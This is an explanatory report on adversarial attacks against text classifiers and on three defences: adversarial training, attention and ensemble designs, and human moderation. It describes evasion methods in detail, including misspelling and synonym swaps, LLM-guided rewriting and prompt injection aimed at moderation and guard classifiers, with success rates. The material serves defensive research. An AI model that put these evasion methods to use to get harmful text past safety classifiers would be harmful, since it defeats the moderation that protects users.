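# Adversarial training, attention-based and ensemble architectures, and human moderation as defences for text systems

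## How text classifiers are attacked, and the three kinds of defence

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. Examples include spam filters, the toxicity detectors that news sites run over readers' comments, and the guard classifiers that screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. All of them learn from examples that people have labelled, and all of them face some writers who try to get forbidden messages through by rewording them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it while its meaning to a human reader stays the same. Researchers were publishing attacks on simple spam filters by 2004, before today's language models existed (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017, *HotFlip*).

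Developers can respond in three broad ways. They can train the model on altered texts, build it so that small alterations matter less, or pass some decisions to human moderators.

### From words to a score and a label

Toxicity detection is a convenient running example because for years anyone could test Perspective, one of the best-known detectors, through a public web page. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), Perspective's developers took millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and trained a model on the ratings. They defined a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and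 Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Because a model computes with numbers, the program first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents the token. Training adjusts the table so that words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Further layers then mix the embeddings so that each token's numbers reflect the words around it, and condense the whole comment into a single list of numbers, *f*.

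The last layer multiplies each number in *f* by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get *z*. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. If *z* is 2, the score is 0.88. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and any comment that scores above it is labelled "toxic". An attacker can change the label without making the comment look innocent, because the edit only has to bring the score below the threshold. Lowering *z* to −1, for instance, reduces the score to 0.27.

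The threshold varies between detectors. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, attacked three hate-speech detectors and counted a text as hateful above 0.356 for Perspective, 0.37 for OpenAI's omni-moderation and 0.5 for an open model, TweetHate. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments. Large language models can also classify text without special training. The operator describes the task in a prompt, and the model replies with a label.

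Much of the weakness lies in the embedding table. A word-based model has a fixed dictionary and gives every string outside it the same "unknown" embedding. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *TextBugger* that one deliberate misspelling can therefore hide an insulting word from the model. Character-based models have no "unknown" entry, but misspellings can also mislead them. In the one that Ebrahimi and colleagues examined, changing "talk" to "taln" moved its embedding next to those of "tall" and "tale".

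### What attackers change

Researchers classify attacks by the size of the piece of text they change. An attacker might start with this invented comment: "Your cooking is dreadful and you should give up."

A character-level attack alters letters, spaces or punctuation, as in "Your cooking is dreadfull and you should give up." Hosseini and colleagues made such changes by hand on Perspective's demonstration page in February 2017. The phrase "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89% for toxicity, and swapping two letters to make "stuipd" lowered the score to 17%. Adding "not", which turns the insult into a denial, lowered it only to 83%. These results suggest that the score depended much more on particular word forms than on what the sentence asserted.

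Jigsaw later rebuilt the system. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described a model that reads characters instead of dictionary words, and reported that it beat strong alternatives on tests that included disguised but readable text. However, *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 attack. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, though the later one concentrates on errors with negation, which better handling of misspellings would not fix.

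Spell checkers offer some protection against character-level attacks, though Hosseini and colleagues warned of more false alarms. They do nothing against a word-level attack, which swaps in other correctly spelt words, as in "Your cooking is awful and you should give up." *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from film reviews, in which a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence once "spotless" had replaced "perfect". Word-level attacks remain strong against current detectors, and they succeeded most often when Becker and colleagues compared character, word and sentence attacks in 2026.

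In a sentence-level attack, the writer rephrases the whole sentence: "Given how dreadful your cooking is, giving up would be wise." Language models have made this easy. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested two large models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An older attack that used generic typos, synonyms and paraphrases succeeded about 0 to 1% of the time. The more elaborate of the paper's own two methods, in which language models guide the rewriting, succeeded on 47 to 100% of texts, depending on the task and the model. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), repeated rewriting got readable harmful text past leading language models about 80% of the time.

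The fourth type of attack keeps the original words and adds new text, as in "Your cooking is dreadful and you should give up. The library opens at nine on Saturdays." The addition doesn't change the correct label, so a sound classifier should return the same answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes such insertions with sentence-level attacks, but this report treats them separately because the added text can also address the model directly. In prompt injection, the writer includes an instruction that competes with the operator's. Sultana and colleagues found that one such attack succeeded on 38 to 100% of texts with Llama-3-70B and on no more than 6% with GPT-4o, whose developer had trained it to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. Adding an argument can work even when adding a command fails. In *Whitewashing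 Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), rebuttals in the style of a human annotator cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on one moderation dataset from 83.9% to 71.3%.

This list will not stay complete. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ContiGuard* that malicious users keep inventing disguises for their text, and that detectors trained on known disguises struggle with new ones.

### What the attacker knows, and how the search runs

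A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its learned parameters, and can use them to compute a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each part of the input would raise the model's error. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose which characters to replace. One forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every possible replacement, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model separately on each one. Against a news-topic classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues needed to change only about 4% of the characters on average to cause an error. Developers can use white-box attacks to estimate how badly a model could fail, but few outsiders have that kind of access to a commercial system.

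A black-box attacker can only send texts and read what comes back. Many services return a confidence score along with the label, and the attacker can use the score to see whether an edit helped even when the label doesn't change. Withholding the score would make attacks harder but not impossible, since the attacker in Sultana and colleagues' experiments saw only labels. Some attackers also collect the service's answers, train their own model to imitate them, and refine a text privately on that copy before trying it on the real target. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model, and an attack designed with a particular defence in mind is called an adaptive attack.

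Most automated word-level attacks follow the same loop. The program ranks the words by their influence on the classifier's current score. It proposes replacements for the most influential word, discards those that break its rules on grammar or similarity, and keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the wanted direction. It then moves to the next word, and continues until the label changes or it reaches a limit. TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, uses this pattern to divide every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating changes and a search method. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way, and many of the attacks had most of their parts in common.

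A few of these programs recur in nearly all the experiments on defences.

| Attack | Access | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | white-box | characters, with a variant for words |
| DeepWordBug | black-box | characters |
| TextBugger | white-box or black-box | characters and words |
| TextFooler | black-box | words, using near neighbours in an embedding table |
| PWWS | black-box | words, using a thesaurus-like database |
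| BERT-Attack | black-box | words, using suggestions from the language model BERT |

TextFooler has become the usual benchmark attack. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and tested it on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that was long the standard base for text classifiers. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. It changed 22% of the words and sent the model an average of 357 queries per item.

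### Why text is harder to study than images

Research on adversarial examples first flourished with images. An attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to detect, and the image still clearly shows a panda or a bus, but text can't be changed invisibly in this way.

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could change the brightness of a pixel. A gradient may point towards a better spot in the embedding space, but there is usually no word at that spot. The attacker has to search among real words instead, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words that can be replaced. With 50 candidate replacements for each of ten words, and the option of leaving any word unchanged, there are 51^10 possible texts, or about 10^17. The loop described above takes only about 500 trials because it treats one word at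 a time. It can miss good combinations, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. The defender would like to train on the worst possible alteration of every text, but there are too many combinations to search for it.

A single substitution can also reverse the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the label, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. Automated attacks can easily make such substitutions, because opposites occur in similar sentences and some embedding tables place them close together. Li and colleagues found while designing TextBugger that "better" was the nearest neighbour of "worst".

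An attack therefore needs a test for whether two texts mean the same thing. No exact test exists, so programs use approximations. A common one converts the two sentences into lists of numbers with a separate model, measures the angle between them, and accepts the edit if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. The choice of cut-off greatly affects the results. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tightened TextFooler's cut-offs to agree with human judgements and added a grammar check, and the attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the original success rate had come from texts that readers would not accept as equivalent. The paper also proposed that descriptions of an attack should specify which of four constraints it meets: keeping the meaning, staying grammatical, staying close to the original spelling, and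 not making a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the setting. A student trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, whereas someone posting an insult may not care if it looks odd.

### Measuring an attack

Papers in this field report most of their results using four terms. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of texts it still classifies correctly after an attacker tries to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model err. The attack budget is the number of edits or queries that the attacker may use.

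Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly before an attack and 30 after it. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its accuracy under attack is 30%. The attacker had no reason to change the 10 texts that the model already got wrong, so the attack success rate is based on the other 90. The attack worked on 60 of them, which gives a success rate of 60/90, or 67%.

Neither of the last two figures is enough alone. A second model that classifies 60 texts correctly before the attack and 30 after it has an attack success rate of only 50%. That looks better than the first model's rate, but both models end up with 30 correct answers, and the second is much worse on ordinary text. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, left generative language models out of their benchmark for a similar reason. The ones they tried had such low clean accuracy that a good robustness figure would have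 been misleading.

Reported attack results also depend on which texts they cover. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that a white-box attack reduced toxicity classifiers to less than 1% accuracy, but that figure covers only the texts on which the attack had already worked. Over the full test sets, it succeeded on 33 to 69% of texts, which is serious but far from total failure. Becker and colleagues found a related problem when they re-ran an earlier study of hate-speech detectors. Six of its 120 sample texts fell below one detector's threshold before they were altered, so they counted as successful attacks. On a fresh sample, success rates dropped by about 6 percentage points on average, though with so few texts, chance may account for some of the drop.

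Budgets differ between studies too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, argued that almost no model survives an attacker with unlimited queries, and fixed common limits before comparing defences. An attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a short news item or 10% in a long film review, try at most 50 synonyms per word, and send at most 50 times as many queries as the text had words. Under these limits, TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%. Few studies use the same limits, however, and *perturber* (2026) reports that each team still writes its own version of the same edits, so robustness numbers from different studies are not directly comparable.

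### Three places to interrupt an attack

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to raise its error, with the correct labels attached, so that it learns to classify them correctly. It targets the step where the attacker tries out replacements. If the training works, a misspelling or synonym no longer changes the model's score much, so the attacker's search finds no useful replacements.

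Architectural defences change how the model combines its evidence. Some adjust the attention weights, which set how much one token contributes to the representation of another, to try to keep any single word from dominating the result. This makes the attack's ranking step less effective, because that step relies on finding a few influential words. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or prediction heads into one decision, since an edit that changes one score may not change the others.

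In human moderation, platforms commonly run an automated check first and pass unclear cases to a person, which *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes as a tiered pipeline. The range of scores that goes to a person is the review band. Within this band, changing the score no longer decides the outcome, because a moderator who reads "stuipd" knows what the writer meant. But the comment has to reach the moderator first. With a review band from 0.3 to 0.7, Hosseini and colleagues' misspelt insult, which scored 0.17, would have passed without review.

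Evidence on these defences comes from several kinds of work. Benchmark experiments run a fixed set of attacks against models with and without a defence, and transfer experiments test a defence on attacks that its training did not include. Proofs establish what an attacker limited to a stated set of edits cannot do. Stress tests use adaptive attackers and stricter rules. Studies with people measure how moderators decide when a classifier assists them, and observation of working platforms records what happens at full scale.

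## Benchmark experiments on adversarial training

Most published work on defending text models uses some form of adversarial training, according to Goyal and colleagues. Nobody can find the most damaging alteration of every training text, so each method uses alterations that take less computation to find. Benchmark experiments compare the methods by running the same attacks against a model trained with each method and against an undefended copy.

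### The objective, and why text makes it costly

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error small. Adversarial training replaces the error on each text with the error on the worst permitted version of that text:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *x*′ in B(*x*) of L(f(*x*′; *θ*), *y*) ]

In the formula, *x* is a training text and *y* is its correct label. B(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that the attacker may produce, such as every text in which synonyms replace up to 30% of the words, and *x*′ is one member of that set. The model's output for *x*′ is f(*x*′; *θ*), where *θ* is the values of the model's parameters, including the embedding table. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. Developers usually define it as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability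 of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13, and a probability of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31. "Max" selects the version with the highest loss. E is the average of this highest loss over the texts and labels the model is likely to encounter, estimated from the training set. "Min" selects the parameters that make this average smallest.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this objective standard in work on images and explained how to pursue it by alternating between two steps. The program finds the worst version of each input for the current parameters, then takes an ordinary training step on that version. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this training step points in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the loss varies smoothly and the search has found the true maximum. Methods for text rarely find the true maximum, because a text has too many possible versions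 to search.

The word-by-word search that real attacks use is slow because every trial replacement requires another run of the model. The developer also has to repeat the search throughout training, because a text that fools the model now may not fool it after its parameters change. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) found that the TextFooler attack took 17,268 seconds on 1,000 texts from IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 of their training reviews once would take four days.

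### Training on attacked texts

The most direct approach is to train on whatever adversarial examples an ordinary attack finds. Yoo and Qi made this practical with A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which simplifies TextFooler's attack loop. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by deleting each one and running the model again, which can mean hundreds of runs for a long review. A2T ranks them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each word's embedding, which it computes for all words in one forward and one backward pass. It then draws replacements from a stored list of near neighbours and checks the result with a small similarity model. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds, with most of the saving coming from gradient ranking.

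The model first trains for one pass over the unaltered texts. Before each of three further passes, the program attacks the current model until it has collected enough altered texts that fool it to equal a fifth of the training set. It labels these texts correctly and trains the model on them together with the originals, weighting the two losses equally. Collecting more altered texts didn't make BERT more robust on IMDB.

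After this training, A2T's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB, but only from 20.9% to 13.2% on Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of short film-review snippets. The starting rates are low because Yoo and Qi imposed strict rules on meaning and grammar. Some of the gain on IMDB may come from more varied training data, since adding reviews machine-translated into German and back, with no attack involved, lowered the success rate to 33.1%. Training on attacked texts lowered it much further, but this was the easiest possible test because training and evaluation used the same attack. Protection against attacks left out of the training was generally weaker.

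### Perturbing the embeddings

Another approach trains the model on shifted embeddings, which need not correspond to real words. Embeddings can be moved by any amount, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced this approach for text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They add the shift *r* = *εg*/‖*g*‖, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, ‖*g*‖ is its length, and *ε* is the chosen size of the shift. They also rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise make the shift negligible by learning very large embeddings.

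As an example of one step, suppose a comment consists of the single word "dreadful", whose embedding is (1.0, 0.5), and a toy classifier computes *z* = 3*a* − 4*b* + 1 from an embedding (*a*, *b*). Then *z* is 2, the toxicity score is 0.88, and the loss for the correct label, "toxic", is 0.13. For this kind of classifier, the gradient of the loss is the score minus 1, multiplied by the weights, which gives −0.12 × (3, −4), or about (−0.36, 0.48). Dividing by its length, 0.60, gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A step size of 0.2 shifts the embedding by (−0.12, 0.16) to (0.88, 0.66), where *z* is 1. The score falls to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31.

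Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Despite its name, it increases the loss here. In the example, a second step would bring the total shift to (−0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4. If the permitted maximum *ε* is 0.3, the projection step scales the shift back to that length, which gives (−0.18, 0.24). At the resulting point, (0.82, 0.74), the score is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

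The outer step adjusts the classifier to do better at that point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula becomes roughly *z* = 3.03*a* − 3.97*b* + 1.04, and the score there rises to 0.64. Real training repeats both parts many thousands of times on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

PGD with *K* steps needs *K* extra passes through the network for each update and then trains only on the final point. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) observed in *FreeLB* that the backward pass at each intermediate point can also supply the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Their method averages these gradients and makes a single update, so the model learns from several versions of every text with about as much computation as PGD. *TAVAT* (2020), short for token-aware virtual adversarial training, makes the perturbations finer-grained by taking account of individual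 tokens.

Miyato et al. and Zhu et al. both mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, rather than to stop attackers. Miyato et al. stated that their method was not meant as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. Zhu et al. argued that an adversary who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter words, since some changes to embeddings can't be produced by any edit to the text.

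The size of the permitted region determines whether that extra freedom covers real attacks. Suppose the embedding of "awful" in the toy example is (0.4, 0.8). It lies 0.67 from "dreadful", outside the radius of 0.3, and gives a score of only 0.27. The classifier would therefore misjudge "awful", and training would not have covered that point. A radius of 0.7 would include it, along with every other point within that distance, possibly including words of opposite meaning.

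### Searching among a word's synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the ball around each word with a region shaped by its synonyms. Their method, ASCC, uses the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, which is the set of all weighted averages of those embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, the hull of three words is a triangle with the words at its corners.

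If the third corner is "terrible", at (1.2, 1.0), then weights of 0.2 for "dreadful", 0.7 for "awful" and 0.1 for "terrible" give the point (0.60, 0.76), where the toy classifier's score is 0.44. To find the worst point, the program follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights instead of the embedding. It computes the weights from unrestricted numbers with a formula that makes them non-negative and sum to 1, so every step stays in the hull without a projection.

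Most points inside a hull are mixtures that match no real word. Dong and colleagues therefore penalise evenly spread weights, which pushes the search towards a corner, which is a real word. In one of their tests, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS, the thesaurus-based attack, from 61.6% to 75.7%. Their largest difference between defences was for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. On IMDB, its accuracy under PWWS was 0.2% without a defence, 11.7% after training within a ball and 77.1% after training within the hull.

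Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had used the same kind of region in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE). During training, DNE draws random mixtures from the hull and uses gradient steps to make them stronger attacks. When deployed, it samples mixtures around the words it receives and averages the model's predictions over them. If an attacker has already replaced "dreadful" with "awful", those samples come from the neighbours of "awful", so DNE enlarges the training hull to include synonyms of synonyms. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to training on mixtures, because each step adjusts the embeddings of all the synonyms together, whereas a step on a single substitute moves only one and distorts its position relative to the rest.

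ASCC and DNE both need a list of synonyms before training starts, and the attacker may be using a different one.

### The 2021 benchmark

The papers that introduced these methods used incompatible tests. Li and colleagues compared the methods under the same attack limits and gave the defender and the attacker different synonym lists. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) on AG News and IMDB.

| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
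|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 93.2 | 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

Every method improved accuracy on attacked text, but none came near the accuracy on unaltered text. Adding attacked texts to the training data worked well on AG News, but Li and colleagues pointed out that this defence has an advantage, because the developer must know which attack will be used to generate the examples. The hull-based methods had performed strongly in their own papers but gave average results here.

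FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the total shift and takes more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB), so it searches further from the original embeddings. These changes alone raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.6% to 51.5%. Under BERT-Attack on the same dataset, however, FreeLB++ scored 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for FreeLB. Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2021 that adversarial training remained the most effective defence available.

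### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin challenged that conclusion in January 2025. They used four classification datasets and two datasets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and attacked full evaluation sets instead of samples. They tested BERT, its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and a more recent embedding model, BGE-M3.

Wang and Lin compared seven existing defences and one of their own. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT perturb embeddings. The other five are regularisation methods, which discourage the model from becoming too sure of its answers. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct label slightly below 100%, and they also tested an adversarial version of it. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Training-time temperature scaling, or TTSO, divides the model's raw scores by 10 during training, which brings its probabilities closer together. In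 their own variant, TTSO++, the divisor also depends on how uncertain the model is about each example.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews. In MRPC the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another.

| Defence | SST2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
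| None | 6.59 | 3.94 | 2.32 | 44.45 |
| PGD | 8.73 | 12.85 | 9.86 | 50.19 |
| FreeLB | 8.57 | 6.66 | 11.48 | 47.04 |
| TAVAT | 10.71 | 8.26 | 8.70 | 52.21 |
| Flooding-X | 11.64 | 5.44 | 7.48 | 49.62 |
| Label smoothing | 12.25 | 13.60 | 6.32 | 48.02 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.54 | 11.07 | 5.97 | 50.80 |
| TTSO | 41.63 | 35.27 | 41.62 | 52.02 |
| TTSO++ | 43.27 | 38.09 | 42.49 | 54.47 |

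On SST2, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 6.59% to 8.73%, or from 120 to 159 of the 1,821 test sentences. But PGD lowered accuracy under TextFooler in four of the twelve combinations of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with these four datasets. The worst case was DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, where accuracy fell from 9.94% to 5.35%.

Wang and Lin conclude that regularisation works better than perturbing embeddings. Their figures strongly support this for temperature scaling, but less so for the other regularisation methods. Both forms of label smoothing beat all three embedding methods on SST2 but lose to all three on MRPC, and Wang and Lin judge Flooding-X ineffective. TextFooler uses the model's scores to guide its search, so temperature scaling, which reshapes those scores, may partly work by disrupting the search rather than by making the classifier more robust.

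The commonsense questions produced much smaller differences. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, undefended RoBERTa kept 57.98% accuracy under TextFooler. PGD raised that to 58.39%, TAVAT to 62.33% and TTSO++ to 63.01%.

### Why the gains differ so much

With PGD training, BERT gained about 2 points under TextFooler attack on SST2, 6 on AG News and 16 on IMDB. The experiments differ in several ways that affect the result, even though the method has the same name in each.

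One difference between the experiments is how they limited the attack. Wang and Lin used the attack library's default settings, without the 2021 benchmark's caps. Li and colleagues had warned that most attacks don't limit the share of words changed and sometimes replace every word in a sentence, which hardly any defence can withstand. The gap between undefended BERT's accuracy of 6.59% on SST2 and 19.1% on AG News therefore reflects differences in the attacks as well as the texts.

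A longer text gives an attacker more words to try. An average IMDB review has 208 words, so the 2021 limit of 10% allows about 21 changes. An average AG News item has 44 words, so its limit of 30% allows about 13. Undefended BERT did worse on the reviews. But length doesn't determine how much a defence helps, since PGD helped more on IMDB than on AG News.

Li and colleagues found that giving the defender the attacker's synonym list raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Earlier studies had commonly assumed that the attacker and defender shared a list, which helps explain their impressive results. A moderation team can't assume this, because the people trying to get past its filter choose their own words.

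Training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues retrained BERT on AG News with PGD and varied only the maximum shift. Accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a maximum of 0.01 and 45.2% with a maximum of 1. Raising the maximum above 1 had no effect because the number and size of the steps already limited how far the search could go. Wang and Lin also set the maximum to 1, but they took only five steps of size 0.03 from a starting shift of about 0.05, so the total shift could not exceed about 0.2. Their low figures for PGD may therefore partly reflect a short search, and a fairer comparison with temperature scaling would include versions that search further, such as FreeLB++.

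In Li and colleagues' experiments with FreeLB++, accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack peaked at 30, and both declined afterwards. They attribute the decline to very large shifts, which produce examples too unlike the original text for the model to learn anything useful from them.

### What it costs

Each step of the inner search needs a forward and a backward pass, so training time rises with the number of steps. Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa's training on three datasets. PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, TAVAT 2.6 to 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.2 to 3.1 times. None of the regularisation methods took more than 1.3 times as long.

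Most of this extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished classifier runs as fast as before. DNE is an exception, because it averages its predictions over random copies of each input. Li and colleagues used 100 copies for an AG News item and 16 for an IMDB review. A platform that screens millions of comments a day would have to make these extra predictions for every comment.

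The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the method. With images, it usually lowers accuracy, by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another, according to Zhu and colleagues. With text, small perturbations of the embeddings often raise it slightly. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a larger model, RoBERTa-large, from 88.5 to 88.8. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT slightly improved BERT's accuracy on unaltered AG News and IMDB texts.

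Miyato and colleagues had found the same with an LSTM. A version of their method that also learns from unlabelled reviews cut the LSTM's error on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. Every form of adversarial training they tested beat every form of training with random shifts. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random shift is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. An adversarial shift follows the direction in which the model is too sensitive, and training then smooths the model's response in that direction.

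Clean accuracy can fall when the altered texts no longer mean the same as the originals. Yoo and Qi saw this when they changed only the source of replacement words. When the replacements were near neighbours in an embedding table adjusted to favour synonyms, BERT's clean accuracy rose on three of four datasets and fell by 0.13 points on the fourth. When the replacements came from a language model, clean accuracy fell on all four, by up to 2.4 points. A language model suggests words that fit the sentence, so it may replace "bad" with "good". The altered text keeps its original label even though its meaning has changed, so the classifier is trained on errors.

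The hull-based methods also reduced clean accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. ASCC lowered BERT's accuracy on unmodified IMDB reviews by 4.3 points, or roughly 43 more errors per thousand reviews. For a filter that processes mostly harmless text, the extra errors could outweigh the benefit of stopping an occasional attack.

### Classifiers built on large language models

Developers now often build classifiers by adapting a large language model, which greatly increases the computation needed for the inner search. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied latent adversarial training, which works like PGD but perturbs the representations in one of the model's inner layers. They estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of the total computation.

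To reduce computation, He and colleagues search for the perturbation on a slimmed-down copy of the model and apply it to the full one. They also freeze the model and train only a small added component, with about 0.01% as many parameters. Together these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with what they describe as a moderate loss of robustness. The component has to act on a stretch of tokens at the end of the text, because when it corrected only the last one, attention carried the disturbance in from the tokens before it.

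Results on large models are as uneven as those on BERT. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested FreeLB as a baseline on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, against character edits, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS. FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 67.3% on FEVER, where the model checks factual claims, and from 40.6% to 65.0% on SIQA. On CSQA, another set of commonsense questions, it lowered accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 22.1%, even though accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 68.1% to 74.1%.

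Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the gap between the smooth shifts used in training and the whole-token changes made in the attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gap mattered on CSQA and not on SIQA. Some of their figures also need careful interpretation. On HotpotQA, a fourth dataset, the undefended model scored 44.0% before the attack and 51.0% under it, although accuracy under attack, as usually defined, can't be higher than accuracy before it.

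### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

All these comparisons count only the alterations that particular programs found. If TextFooler fails on a text, another search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack overstates how well the model would do against the worst permitted version. Accuracy can also be understated, because a benchmark that runs the attack on its default settings counts invalid alterations as the model's mistakes, and Morris and colleagues found these to be common with TextFooler. The two errors don't cancel predictably, so an accuracy of 43% under attack isn't an estimate of how often a classifier would stop a determined person.

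The attacks are also old. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler (2019) and TextBugger (2018), and they acknowledge that the library they used supports only attacks developed before 2021. Neither attack rewrites whole sentences or adds an argument addressed to the model. If Sultana and colleagues had tested their large-model classifiers with only the older attack they tried, the classifiers would have seemed nearly safe.

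Fixed attacks can also hide the benefit of a defence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (August 2026) describes a classifier that looks for instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. Its adversarial training combines perturbations of the model's internal features with paraphrases written by a language model. On one test suite, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time before adversarial training, so no defence could have improved on that result. Adaptive attacks on the same classifier succeeded 8% of the time.

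## Whether training against one attack protects against others

A moderation team can train a model only on the attacks it knows about, so much of the value of adversarial training depends on robustness transfer, where training against one kind of attack also protects against another. Researchers measure this by training several copies of a model, each against a different attack, and testing every copy against all the attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this for three kinds of text-scoring model in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

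### Models that score text

A retriever is the first stage of a search engine. It converts the query and every passage in a collection into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A reranker then scores each of the top passages again by reading it together with the query. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. A toxicity detector also gives a text a single score, so the results are relevant to moderation, although the attackers here try to raise the score rather than lower it, as someone evading a detector would.

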